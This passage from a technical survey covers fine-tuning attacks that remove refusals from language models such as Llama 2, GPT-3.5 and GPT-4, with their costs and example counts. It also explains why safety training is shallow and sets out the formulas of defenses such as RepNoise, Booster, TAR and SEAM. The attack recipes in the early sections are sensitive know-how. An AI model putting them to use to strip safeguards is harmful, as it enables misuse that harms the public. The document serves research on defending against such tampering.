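The restriction to tiny perturbations contributed greatly to the first two outcomes. Because every attacker has the same ε, results from different years can be compared. The limit also makes the inner maximization small enough to approximate with a gradient search, and it provides a radius to certify. But protection may not extend far beyond the chosen limit. Mądry's digit classifier, trained with ε = 0.3, lost accuracy sharply when the attacker was allowed slightly larger perturbations.

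### Was it the right problem?

By 2020 there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and some researchers think the focus on small perturbations drew effort away from realistic attacks. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter can crop it, draw on it or choose a different picture, and the change doesn't have to be invisible. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) adds that AutoAttack, the standard test, is unrealistically strong, since simple detectors catch its images almost every time, while other attacks succeed about as often and are much harder to detect. It also argues that results on tiny images carry over poorly to larger ones. The detection result is weaker evidence, because AutoAttack isn't designed to avoid detection and earlier detectors failed once attackers tried to evade them.

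Croce and colleagues reply that resistance to small changes is necessary but not sufficient. An attacker with more freedom can still make small changes, so a network that fails against those changes fails against the stronger attacker too. They also found that networks with higher robust accuracy tended to do better on photographs from other sources, and list uses outside security, such as making networks easier to interpret. They accept that a good score doesn't make a deployed system safe. Their reply justifies small perturbations as a minimum test, but doesn't show that they deserved so much of the field's attention.

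### What carries over to fine-tuning

In the race over adversarial images, the attacker could change a picture only within a bound, ε, based on human perception, because the altered picture was meant to look the same. Changes to a model's weights have no such limit. No one inspects a downloaded model to see how far its weights have moved, and the attacker can change them by any amount that leaves the model useful. Researchers can fix an attack budget instead, but they then have to assume how much money and time an attacker will spend, and computing gets cheaper after the release.

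In both fields, anyone can repeat a test by rerunning the attack on public weights, but testing takes much more compute for fine-tuning. AutoAttack searches for a change to one image at a time, whereas each attempt at tampering is a training run, and the TamperBench search described earlier used 40 runs for each pairing of model and attack. A defender who wants to copy adversarial training also needs much more compute. On images, a round of adversarial training with ten attack steps takes about nine times as much compute as a normal round, and a realistic fine-tuning attack can take hundreds or thousands of steps. A partly successful defense also protects less against fine-tuning. An image classifier with 73 percent robust accuracy still defeats the attacker on most images, while one successful fine-tuning run can remove a model's refusals across many kinds of request.

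The largest difference from open-weight models is that a company running an image classifier on its own servers can replace it when a better one appears. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) studied a defender and an attacker who both adapt, as with spam filters. Their game has stable outcomes, in which the defender varies the detection rule at random and neither side gains by changing strategy alone. The attacker's payoff is the reward from the attack minus a penalty c_d if the defender detects it. For someone fine-tuning a downloaded model in private, c_d is close to zero, so the attacker picks the most rewarding attack whatever detection rule the defender has chosen. A developer who releases weights therefore has to make the attack itself harder to carry out.

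## How easily does fine-tuning remove safety training?

Removing ordinary safety training takes very little work. Four research groups showed this in October and November 2023, a few months after Meta released the weights of Llama 2 and OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. Meta had used about 100,000 safety examples to train the chat version of Llama 2, and the researchers needed a hundred or fewer examples of their own to undo most of the effect.

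### The attacks of late 2023

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and GPT-3.5 Turbo on small sets of harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They could reach GPT-3.5 Turbo only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions, based on the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. With ten training examples, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo answers that got the worst rating rose from 1.8 to 88.8 percent, and the training cost less than 20 cents. For Llama 2, the share rose from 0.3 to 50 percent with ten examples and to 80 percent with a hundred.

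The examples didn't have to be harmful. The same group wrote ten conversations with nothing objectionable in them that trained the model to act as an absolutely obedient assistant. The share of worst-rated answers then reached 87 percent for GPT-3.5 and 72 percent for Llama 2. None of the moderation tools the group tried flagged the conversations.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Shadow Alignment* that eight open-weight models from five organizations shared this weakness. The attack used 100 examples and about an hour of GPU time. The models gave prohibited answers to between 0 and 25.5 percent of 200 test questions before the attack, and to between 98 and 99.5 percent afterward. The test questions came from three categories of misuse that the training examples left out, so the models had learned to comply in general. The effect of training in English also carried over to Chinese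 and French. Average scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, for example, fell from 55.8 to 55.1.

Larger models were no safer. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, used LoRA on a single GPU and spent less than $200, including generating the training data. The original 70-billion-parameter model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, and the altered one refused 5. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 62 percent before fine-tuning and 63 percent after. An annotator read all of the altered model's responses to check for refusals that a search for stock phrases had missed, but a count of refusals doesn't measure how useful the answers were.

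Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, then attacked GPT-4, the most capable model of the time, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The answers in their 340 training examples came from an open-weight model, a copy of Llama 2 that no longer refused. Fine-tuning raised the share of 59 test prompts that got a harmful answer from 6.8 to 94.9 percent, at an estimated total cost of under $245. Most of those prompts came from the same pool as the training prompts, which made the test fairly easy. Of 16 harder prompts, the model complied with ten directly and with the other six only after further conversation. OpenAI added filters after the researchers reported the problem, but their training examples still passed when the paper was written.

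Each group defined success differently, so these percentages aren't directly comparable. But the effect is so large on every measure that the differences in definition hardly matter.

Costs have since fallen. *Badllama 3* (2024) describes using standard methods to remove the safety training from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in five minutes for under 50 cents, and from the 70-billion-parameter version in 45 minutes for under $2.50. Newer methods cut the times to one minute and 30 minutes, respectively. The result is an add-on smaller than 100 megabytes, which anyone who has downloaded the model can attach to their own copy without repeating the fine-tuning.

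### Harmless data can do it too

In the 2023 study by Qi and colleagues, fine-tuning on popular datasets of everyday instructions also weakened refusals. One pass through Alpaca, one such dataset, raised the share of answers rated most harmful from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama 2. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023) reports a larger effect on GPT-4. OpenAI's filter blocked the openly harmful datasets but let through the benign ones, which raised the model's average harmfulness score from 1.07 to 4.6 out of 5.

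The problem remains in recent models. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on five ordinary datasets, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. The effect depended heavily on the dataset. Among the seven models in the main experiment, the Alpaca dataset weakened refusals in all 21 runs, while a set of school math problems did so in only one model. Repeating a run with a different random seed could change the result by as much as 26 points, so developers learn little about one fine-tuned copy by testing another.

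### Why so little training is enough

One explanation is that refusals depend on a small part of the network. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much each weight in two Llama 2 chat models contributed to refusals and to ordinary answers. About 3 percent of the weights mattered for refusals but not much for ordinary answers. Removing them raised the success rate of harmful requests from zero to over 90 percent in some tests and left general ability mostly intact.

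Freezing those weights helped only against small amounts of fine-tuning, a sign that safety doesn't depend on them alone. Wei and colleagues suggest that further training builds new routes around the original mechanism. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also warns against generalizing from parts found in particular models, and says they don't show that safety as a whole is "merely an appended filter."

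Another explanation concerns the opening of the answer. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each depending on the ones before. The probability of a harmful answer is therefore

P(answer) = P(first token) × P(rest, given the first token).

If both factors start at 0.8, the probability of the whole answer is 0.64. Safety training can cut this to 0.0008 by lowering the first factor to 0.001 and leaving the second alone. The model then almost never begins the answer, but it is as likely as before to finish once it has begun, so an attacker only has to restore the first factor.

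Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that real models come close to this pattern. On harmful answers, the predictions of safety-trained Llama 2 and Gemma models differed from those of their pretrained-only versions far more in the first few tokens than later on. Starting the answer with a refusal was also enough to make a model without safety training look safe. Llama 2 without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of test requests, but to only 2.1 percent when the researchers began its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot."

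Fine-tuning attacks change the first few tokens of a model's response most. The attack success rate against the Llama 2 chat model rose from 1.5 percent to 22 percent after two training steps on harmful examples, 76 percent after four and 88 percent after six. Penalizing changes to the first five tokens during an attack reduced the final rate from 88.9 percent to 4.6 percent. This is good evidence that the opening tokens matter, but the penalty works as a defense only for a company that runs the fine-tuning itself.

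The pattern probably comes from how developers teach refusals. People who write example answers don't begin to help with a crime and then stop halfway, so the training data rarely contains such a reversal. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, training on its own answers also gives it little practice at recovering from a harmful start. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that the training signal itself is concentrated on the early tokens of an answer.

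Developers can train refusals to extend past the first few tokens of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a training method that suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between tokens 20 and 100 as a standard method did. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 to recover from harmful openings, attacks that supplied the first five tokens of an answer succeeded 2.8 percent of the time, down from 42.1 percent. Fine-tuning on harmful examples still worked against that model, though less well in several cases. Shallow refusals therefore explain only part of the vulnerability to fine-tuning.

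Safety training also leaves the model's knowledge in place, so an attacker doesn't have to teach the model any chemistry. The attacked models kept their general test scores, and on WMDP, the proxy test for weapons-related knowledge, models score about the same before and after an attack. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites a theoretical argument by Ji and colleagues that further training tends to pull a model back toward its pretraining, which used far more data than its safety training did.

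In 2026 experiments, Cao and colleagues tested whether a weakened model can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained a simple classifier on the original model's internal activations and applied it unchanged to every fine-tuned copy. It separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly at the end of the user's request in all 138 copies, including one that complied with 92 percent of harmful requests. But at the last position before the answer begins, the separation had shrunk to a median of 38 percent of its original size in the copies with weakened refusals, compared with 87 percent in the others. This fits the account based on opening tokens, since the model computes the first token of its answer at that position. The classifier can't establish that the model uses the information it detects, and the experiments covered only fine-tuning on harmless data.

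### Altered models in circulation

The techniques spread quickly beyond research groups. Stokel-Walker's July 2026 count found more than 6,500 models with disabled safeguards on Hugging Face. The count relied on tags, so it leaves out untagged models and may include many versions of the same one. Casper and colleagues also put the number of text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards in the thousands. Neither figure shows how many people use the models or for what.

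The clearest documented misuse involves images. According to Casper and colleagues, altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also cite research that identified text models fine-tuned for malicious tasks, but there is much less evidence that altered text models have caused harm than that they are available. Nobody monitors private use, so a lack of recorded cases is only weak evidence that misuse is rare. Not every download of an altered model is an attack, since some people simply dislike refusals.

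### Do larger models resist better?

Larger models don't seem to resist deliberate attacks any better than smaller ones, and removing their safeguards exposes more dangerous knowledge. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured both effects in Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. They asked each model dangerous questions about biology, chemistry and cyberattacks, then multiplied the share it complied with by its accuracy on the matching part of WMDP. The "safety gap" is how much this score rises when someone removes the safeguards.

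Fine-tuning the largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, on 51 harmful examples left its accuracy on the biology questions at 85 percent but raised its compliance from 3 to 80 percent. Its score, which is accuracy multiplied by compliance, therefore rose from 0.03 to 0.68, a gap of 0.65. The table gives the biology results for both families, with scores and gaps calculated from the published accuracy and compliance figures.

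| Model | Accuracy before | Compliance before | Compliance after | Score after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 66% | 3% | 70% | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 82% | 18% | 78% | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1, 405B | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 51% | 74% | 51% | 0.23 | −0.15 |
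| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 67% | 75% | 79% | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 75% | 43% | 98% | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 81% | 20% | 95% | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72B | 84% | 21% | 92% | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The gap grows with size in both families, though not at every step and not always for the same reason. More than half of the increase between the 1.5-billion and 72-billion Qwen models comes from the larger model refusing more often before the attack. The earlier 70-billion Llama 3.1 model complied with 39 percent of the biology requests before the attack, so its gap was only 0.34. Its score after the attack was 0.66, almost as high as the 405-billion model's, so the smaller gap doesn't make it safer. The score after the attack is therefore more useful than the gap for someone deciding whether to release weights.

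Larger models also lost less quality. After the attack, the rated quality of answers to harmless trivia questions fell from 80 to 58 percent for the smallest Llama model, but only from 97 to 92 percent for the largest. Canceling the component associated with refusal barely changed quality wherever the researchers got it to work. Larger models do need more hardware, and the researchers had to compress the 405-billion-parameter model to fine-tune it on a machine with eight high-end GPUs.

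The evidence is mixed on whether accidental weakening is worse in larger models. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, versions of Qwen3-8B with weakened refusals complied with 23 to 34 percent of harmful requests, compared with 13 to 22 percent for Qwen3-32B. But when Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama models on 1,000 examples with only safe answers, many of them explicit refusals, compliance with the biology requests reached 26 percent in the smallest model and 77 percent in the largest.

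The safety gap is a rough measure because it relies on WMDP, and it could overstate what an altered model can do. Dombrowski and colleagues also studied only two model families, both with ordinary safety training. They did not test models with purpose-built defenses. Zloczower and colleagues ran 72 attacks on such models, and every attack left the model more harmful than it was at release.

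## How do the defenses against harmful fine-tuning work?

Defenses against harmful fine-tuning change a model's weights before release, so that later training on harmful examples either makes little progress or ruins the model. Designers have to guess how an attacker will train, and they have made several different guesses.

### Self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, introduced the idea, which they called task blocking. A blocked model should work as well as before on the tasks its developer wants, but adapting it to a harmful task should cost so much that an attacker would rather start from scratch. The cost could be extra data or extra computing. They concentrated on data and measured the advantage that a pretrained model gives an attacker who has n examples:

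E(n) = max over f of M(f(θ, Dₙ)) − max over f of M(f(θʳ, Dₙ))

Here θ stands for the pretrained weights, θʳ for random weights, Dₙ for the n examples and M for the score on the harmful task. The attacker tries various fine-tuning procedures f and keeps the best result. If the best procedure reaches 85 percent accuracy from the pretrained weights and 60 percent from random ones, pretraining gives the attacker a 25-point advantage. Ideal task blocking would reduce this advantage to zero or less.

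Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), has two nested loops. The inner loop simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model on the harmful task for K steps. The outer loop then adjusts the original weights to minimize

ℓ_d − (1/K) × (ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_K),

where ℓ_d is the loss on the desired task and ℓ_k is the harmful-task loss after k simulated steps. The minus sign means that the defender is trying to leave the simulated attacker with a high loss. The simulated attacker also gets better during this process, because MLAC tunes its learning rate and output layer to make the attack stronger.

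Henderson and colleagues tried MLAC on a very small language model that classified professional biographies. They wanted it to identify each person's profession, the desired task, while blocking attackers from training it to identify gender. They reported that attackers did about as well starting from the blocked model as from random weights. Simulating 16 steps was nearly enough for this result against attackers who took up to 1,000 steps, whereas an older method with no simulated steps gave no apparent protection. The results were encouraging, but a tiny classifier with one desired task has far fewer abilities to preserve than a chatbot.

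Despite the name "self-destructing," MLAC is meant to stop the model from learning one task, and nothing in its formula damages the model's other abilities. Some later defenses do aim to damage those abilities.

### Fifteen defenses and four formulas

Zloczower and colleagues sorted fifteen defenses, MLAC included, into the two strategies described earlier: anchoring, which should keep the harmful loss L_h high, and self-destruction, which should make the ordinary loss L_c rise as L_h falls. They also identified four templates for the loss that the defender minimizes before release. Each builds on an alignment loss,

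L_align(θ) = L_s(θ) + L_c(θ),

where L_s is the loss on refusing harmful requests. The templates simplify somewhat. Vaccine and SEAM, for instance, train on refusals without a separate term for ordinary tasks.

| Template | Defense | Strategy | What the defender does before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vaccine | Anchoring | Trains refusals while disturbing the activations in every layer |
| 1 | T-Vaccine | Anchoring | Does the same in selected layers |
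| 1 | VAA | Anchoring | Trains refusals under changed weights, focusing on the examples the model handles worst |
| 1 | SAM-unlearning | Anchoring | Unlearns harmful material under changed weights |
| 1 | LoX | Anchoring | Amplifies the main weight changes that safety training made, without further training |
| 1 | AntiDote | Anchoring | Trains against harmful LoRA add-ons generated by a second network |
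| 2 | RepNoise | Anchoring | Makes activations on harmful answers resemble random noise |
| 2 and 3 | KT-IPA | Anchoring | Scrambles activations on harmful inputs, then trains against simulated attacks |
| 3 | Booster | Anchoring | Reduces the progress made by one simulated harmful step |
| 3 | Antibody | Anchoring | Preserves a generic refusal after one simulated harmful step |
| 3 | MLAC | Anchoring | Keeps harmful loss high throughout a simulated attack |
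| 3 | TAR | Anchoring | Keeps predictions uninformative, or refusals preferred, throughout a simulated attack |
| 3 | CTRAP | Self-destruction | Makes one simulated harmful step ruin ordinary conversation |
| 4 | SEAM | Self-destruction | Makes harmful and ordinary training pull in opposite directions |
| 4 | SDD | Self-destruction | Teaches fluent but irrelevant answers to harmful requests |

Some of these placements are debatable. Zloczower and colleagues put AntiDote under template 1 in their tables but also use it as an example of template 3, because the harmful add-ons are a kind of simulated attack. The list leaves out pretraining data filtering and methods that slow training by reshaping the weights.

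### Template 1: safe under small changes

The defender can train the model to stay safe even when something disturbs it:

L(θ) = max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ) + λL_c(θ)

Δ is the set of disturbances the defender prepares for, δ is the worst of them, and λ sets how much extra weight ordinary ability gets. The formula closely resembles the one for adversarial training on images, except that δ changes the model's weights or activations, depending on the defense, instead of a picture.

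Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) focused on activations in *Vaccine*. They fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama 2 on data containing different proportions of harmful examples, then measured how far its activations had moved on the original safety examples. With more harmful data, the activations moved further and the model became more harmful. They concluded that this movement, which they called harmful embedding drift, caused the model's refusals to fail. The correlation fits that explanation but doesn't establish it.

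Each step of Vaccine's training takes two passes through the network. The first finds the disturbance that most increases the loss on refusals. For layer l it is

ε_l = ρ × g_l / ‖g‖,

where g_l is the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's activations, ‖g‖ is the length of the gradients for all layers taken together, and ρ is the total size of the disturbance. Suppose a network has two layers with a single activation each, and the gradients are 0.3 and 0.4. Their combined length is 0.5, so with ρ = 2 the disturbances are 1.2 and 1.6, and they raise the loss by about 1.0. The second pass adds these disturbances and updates the weights so that the model refuses in spite of them.

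Vaccine requires only harmful requests paired with refusals, which are easy to collect. But the method has to hold activations, gradients and disturbances for every layer in memory. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) uses less memory by disturbing only some of the layers.

According to Zloczower and colleagues, vulnerability-aware alignment (VAA) starts with a trial attack to see which safety examples the model forgets and which it retains. It then trains the model on both groups while disturbing the weights, focusing more on whichever group the model is doing worse on. This should help when a model scores well on average but its refusals are fragile on a few kinds of request.

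A template 1 defense widens the region of safe behavior around the released weights but leaves the underlying harmful ability in place. The model should therefore keep refusing harmful requests through the first updates of an attacker's fine-tuning.

### Template 2: removing harmful information

If an attack succeeds by reusing what the model already knows, the defender can try to destroy that material:

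L(θ) = L_align(θ) − βL_h(θ) + αR_purge(θ; D_h)

D_h is a set of harmful examples, and R_purge measures how much usable structure remains in the model's activations on them. The weights α and β set the strength of the two added terms. Because L_h has a minus sign, minimizing the formula raises the harmful loss.

RepNoise is the main example. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, trained it on 10,000 harmful questions, each paired with a harmful answer and a safe one, usually a refusal. They minimized

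L = ℓ_stability + α·ℓ_noise − β·ℓ_ascent.

The stability term, ℓ_stability, is the ordinary loss on the safe answers. Keeping it low preserves refusals and fluent language.

The defender raises the ascent term, ℓ_ascent, which is the loss on the harmful answers. RepNoise computes this loss at every layer by feeding that layer's activations directly into the model's output layer and measuring how well they predict the harmful answer. The loss can grow large enough to outweigh the other terms, so in practice the defender uses its logarithm.

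The noise term, ℓ_noise, measures how much the activations on harmful answers differ from random numbers drawn from a bell curve. It uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, which is near zero when two sets of samples appear to come from the same distribution. Lowering the term makes the activations on harmful answers look more like noise.

Both harmful-answer terms exclude any text that the harmful and safe versions share, which is mostly the question. The model can therefore still process the question and detect that it should refuse.

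Working on every layer matters because raising the output loss alone mostly changes the last few layers, leaving information in the earlier ones that an attacker could reuse. When Rosati and colleagues kept roughly the first ten layers fixed while applying RepNoise, the model was as easy to attack as an undefended one.

The defense aims to give an attacker a high starting loss on harmful answers and make that loss hard to reduce. Fine-tuning normally makes small adjustments to features that are already useful. The defense is meant to remove the features that are useful for harmful answers, so that the attacker has to rebuild them, without affecting training on harmless tasks.

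The paper supports this with a theoretical argument. It treats fine-tuning as a path from the released weights to harmful ones, and argues that the path becomes less likely as the activations carry less information about harmful inputs. The derivation ignores the randomness of training and another term that affects how easily training moves between weights. It also gives no minimum number of steps an attacker would need. RepNoise removes only part of the information about harmful inputs, since harmful and harmless texts could still be told apart along one main direction of the activations.

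### Template 3: rehearsing the attack

Template 3 generalizes MLAC's approach. The defender simulates an attack during training and judges the model by its state afterward:

L(θ) = L_align(θ) + λR(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ; D_h)

SimAttack is the simulated attack, which produces the weights θ′. R penalizes undesirable behavior at those weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, used the simplest version, which looks one step ahead. They minimized

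f(w) + λ[h(w) − h(w′)], where w′ = w − α∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖.

Here w is the model's weights, f is the loss on refusals, and h is the loss on harmful answers. The simulated attacker takes a step of length α in the direction that lowers h fastest. The part in square brackets is how much this step helps the attacker.

Suppose the harmful loss is 3.0 before the simulated step and 2.4 after it. The attacker's gain is the drop of 0.6, and with λ = 5 the penalty is 5 × 0.6 = 3.0. Training shifts the weights toward values where the same step lowers the loss by less. If the loss there falls only from 3.0 to 2.9, the penalty is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. For a short step, the gain is about α times the steepness of the harmful loss, so training has made the slope about a sixth as steep. If every later step lowered the loss by the same amount as the first, the attacker would need 20 steps instead of four to get from 3.0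 to 1.0.

The penalty depends only on the size of the drop. A model whose harmful loss fell from 1.0 to 0.9 would also incur a penalty of 0.5, even though it already produces harmful answers fairly readily, so Booster relies on f to keep the model refusing. The formula also doesn't cover the second step, so the slope could become steep again past w′ without affecting the penalty.

Calculating exactly how w affects w′ requires second derivatives, which are impractical to compute for a large model, so Huang and colleagues treat this part of the calculation as a constant. Each training step then takes three gradient passes: one on refusals, one on harmful answers at w, and one on harmful answers at w′. They used 5,000 refusals and 5,000 harmful answers.

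TAR, short for tampering attack resistance, simulates a much longer attack. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues designed it both to remove weapons-related knowledge and to protect refusals (*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, 2024). To remove knowledge, the defender needs texts on the forbidden subject and a separate set of harmless material. The simulated attacker trains on 80 percent of the forbidden texts, and the defender uses the rest to judge the result.

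The defender first installs an ordinary safeguard. For dangerous knowledge, the defender pushes the model's activations on each token of forbidden text toward a random vector assigned to that token. At this stage, it doesn't matter if the safeguard is easy to remove.

The defender then simulates a 64-step fine-tuning attack and checks the model at several points along the way. Gradients from these checks show how to change the weights so that the attack would have gone worse. The defender applies them to the weights as they were before the attack, then starts again. The full objective is to minimize

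λ_TR × E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain × L_retain(θ),

where E is the average over the simulated attacks and the two λs balance resistance against ordinary ability. L_retain has two parts. One is the usual loss on harmless text, and the other penalizes any movement of the activations on that text away from where they were when this stage began.

L_TR scores the model after the attack. Tamirisa and colleagues tried using the attacker's own loss with its sign reversed, as in MLAC, but the model learned to make the attacker's loss rise sharply in the first few steps, and it was soon low again. They got better results by maximizing entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, like that of Llama 3, the maximum is ln 128,000, or about 11.8, reached when the model gives every token the same probability.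 For refusals, L_TR instead rewards the model for still preferring a refusal to a harmful answer after the attack.

An attacker training on forbidden texts should see the loss stay high and flat. Tamirisa and colleagues published one 1,000-step run in which it never fell below 7, a loss equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of about 1 in 1,100. The plateau lasted longer as they lengthened the simulated attack from 8 steps to 64. But longer simulations take more compute, and knowledge removal took 750 rounds, or about 48,000 simulated attack steps. Tracing the effect of the original weights through all 64 steps would have taken too much compute, so they used an approximation that treated the total change made by the attack as fixed.

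The simulated attacks need to be varied as well as long. After one kind of attack defeated an early version of TAR, its designers added a similar attack to the training set, and TAR became much better at resisting that kind.

TAR also has an effect like self-destruction, since models whose safeguard survived an attack tended to score low on general knowledge afterward. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this a problem for the attacker, but point out that ordinary users could damage their own models if their training data happened to include forbidden material.

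CTRAP deliberately causes this kind of damage using a simulated attack. Zloczower and colleagues describe the defender as taking one harmful step, then training the resulting model to answer general conversation with a fixed error token. The released model talks normally, but a step in the harmful direction should push it toward repeating that token.

### Template 4: making harmful training self-defeating

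The defender can also tie harmful learning to the loss of ordinary ability without simulating an attack:

L(θ) = L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ; D_h, D_c)

D_c is a set of ordinary examples, and L_couple is low when training on D_h would make the model worse at D_c.

SEAM does this with gradients. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, used 4,000 harmful questions with harmful answers, refusals to the same questions written by GPT-4o, and 4,000 ordinary instructions with answers. Their loss has three terms:

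L = L_ul + αL_up + βL_sd

L_sd, the self-destruction term, is the cosine similarity between g_a, the gradient on harmful examples, and g_b, the gradient on ordinary ones. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Training pushes it toward −1. A small step of size η that follows the harmful gradient downhill changes the ordinary loss by about

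−η × ‖g_a‖ × ‖g_b‖ × cosine.

Suppose the harmful gradient has length 2, the ordinary gradient has length 3, and η is 0.1. If the cosine between them is 0.2, the step lowers the ordinary loss by 0.12, so harmful training slightly improves the model's general performance. If the cosine is −0.8, the step raises the ordinary loss by 0.48. The harmful loss falls by about 0.4 in both cases, so in the second case the model still learns what the attacker wanted, but each step damages its general performance.

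A short attack might not damage the model enough, so SEAM also has an unlearning term, L_ul. This term raises the loss on harmful answers before release, which means the attacker needs more fine-tuning and does more damage in the process. Wang and colleagues compute L_ul layer by layer, as in RepNoise, and take its logarithm so that it doesn't ruin the model immediately.

L_up is the loss on refusals. It offsets the unlearning term and trains models to refuse if they don't already. Wang and his coauthors found that it preserved general ability better than training on ordinary answers did.

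Lowering L_sd requires knowing how the two gradients change as the weights change. That information is in the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives. For a model with 7 billion weights, it would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. SEAM avoids computing it by shifting the weights a tiny distance ε in a chosen direction v and recalculating the gradient:

Hv ≈ [g(θ + εv) − g(θ)] / ε

H is the Hessian and g is either of the two gradients. The error shrinks as ε gets smaller, but if ε is too small, rounding makes the subtraction inaccurate.

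SEAM is meant to keep the model refusing harmful requests after light fine-tuning and make it unable to write coherently after heavy fine-tuning. It therefore combines anchoring with self-destruction, although Zloczower and colleagues classify it as self-destruction.

SDD, or self-degraded defense, relies on its training data instead of a special formula. The defender trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent, high-quality text about something unrelated. An attacker has to undo that habit, which the designers expect to damage the model's general ability to follow instructions. The link between undoing the defense and losing ordinary ability is less direct than in SEAM, because SDD's training doesn't measure whether that ability would fall.

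### What each template assumes about the attacker

Zloczower and colleagues argue that each template protects against a limited model of the attacker, and that nothing enforces those limits after release.

Template 1 assumes that the attack won't disturb the model more than the defender allowed for. In Vaccine, that allowance is ρ, which the defender picks before seeing any attack. Each fine-tuning step may be small, but the steps add up, and an attacker can keep training until the activations or weights are outside the protected region.

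With template 2, the attacker is supposed to depend on harmful features already in the model when it was defended. RepNoise scrambles the ones that the defender's examples activate. But it can't stop further training from building new features, and other kinds of harmful text may activate features it never scrambled. Rosati and colleagues say that defenders must collect examples from every domain they want to protect.

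Template 3 works only if the real attack resembles the rehearsed one. Booster and CTRAP rehearse one step and TAR rehearses 64, so protection against longer attacks depends on generalization. So does protection against attacks that use different data or a different fine-tuning method. For example, TAR's simulated attackers all changed the full set of weights, whereas many real users train LoRA add-ons.

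Template 4 works only if the link between harmful and ordinary learning survives the attack. SEAM makes the gradients for harmful and ordinary learning oppose each other at the released weights, but both gradients change as soon as the weights move, and after enough steps they may no longer be opposed. The design also relies on the attacker doing nothing to maintain the model's other abilities while training on harmful examples.

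Every defense that trains on harmful examples also requires the developer to know in advance what to block. Henderson and colleagues acknowledged this in their original proposal and compared it to security work in which defenders play the attacker to find weaknesses.

Vaccine and Booster were built for fine-tuning services, so they also assume that harmful examples are mixed with harmless ones. But someone who has downloaded the weights can train on harmful examples alone.

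## What happened when outsiders re-tested the first defenses?

RepNoise and TAR both failed in 2024 when other researchers ran the designers' own attacks a few more times. Small changes to those attacks made them succeed more reliably. Outside researchers who tested unlearning in the same period found that most of the supposedly removed knowledge was still in the weights.

### What the designers first reported

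Rosati and colleagues attacked a Llama 2 chat model protected by RepNoise by fine-tuning it on up to 10,000 harmful questions and answers. A classifier rated the model's answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). After the largest attacks, the unprotected model scored between 0.72 and 0.74, and the protected one 0.12 or 0.13. The protected model's score stayed at or below 0.14 even when the attack used categories of harm that were not in the defense's training data, such as crime or violence. The protected model did about as well as the original on general tests and could still learn harmless tasks.

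The same experiments also tested Vaccine, a defense developed by other researchers. After attacks with 10,000 examples, a model protected by Vaccine scored between 0.72 and 0.76, no better than a model with no defense. The test was harsh because Vaccine was built for companies that run the fine-tuning themselves.

Tamirisa and colleagues made a bolder claim for TAR. In the first version of their paper, they tested it against 28 attacks, most of which ran for 1,000 training steps and some for 5,000. After these attacks, the protected Llama 3 model averaged 31.3 percent on WMDP's biology questions, where random guessing would score 25 percent. A model protected by RMU, an unlearning method that Li and colleagues published along with WMDP, averaged 57.7 percent. However, the paper reported that TAR failed against the two attacks that used LoRA.

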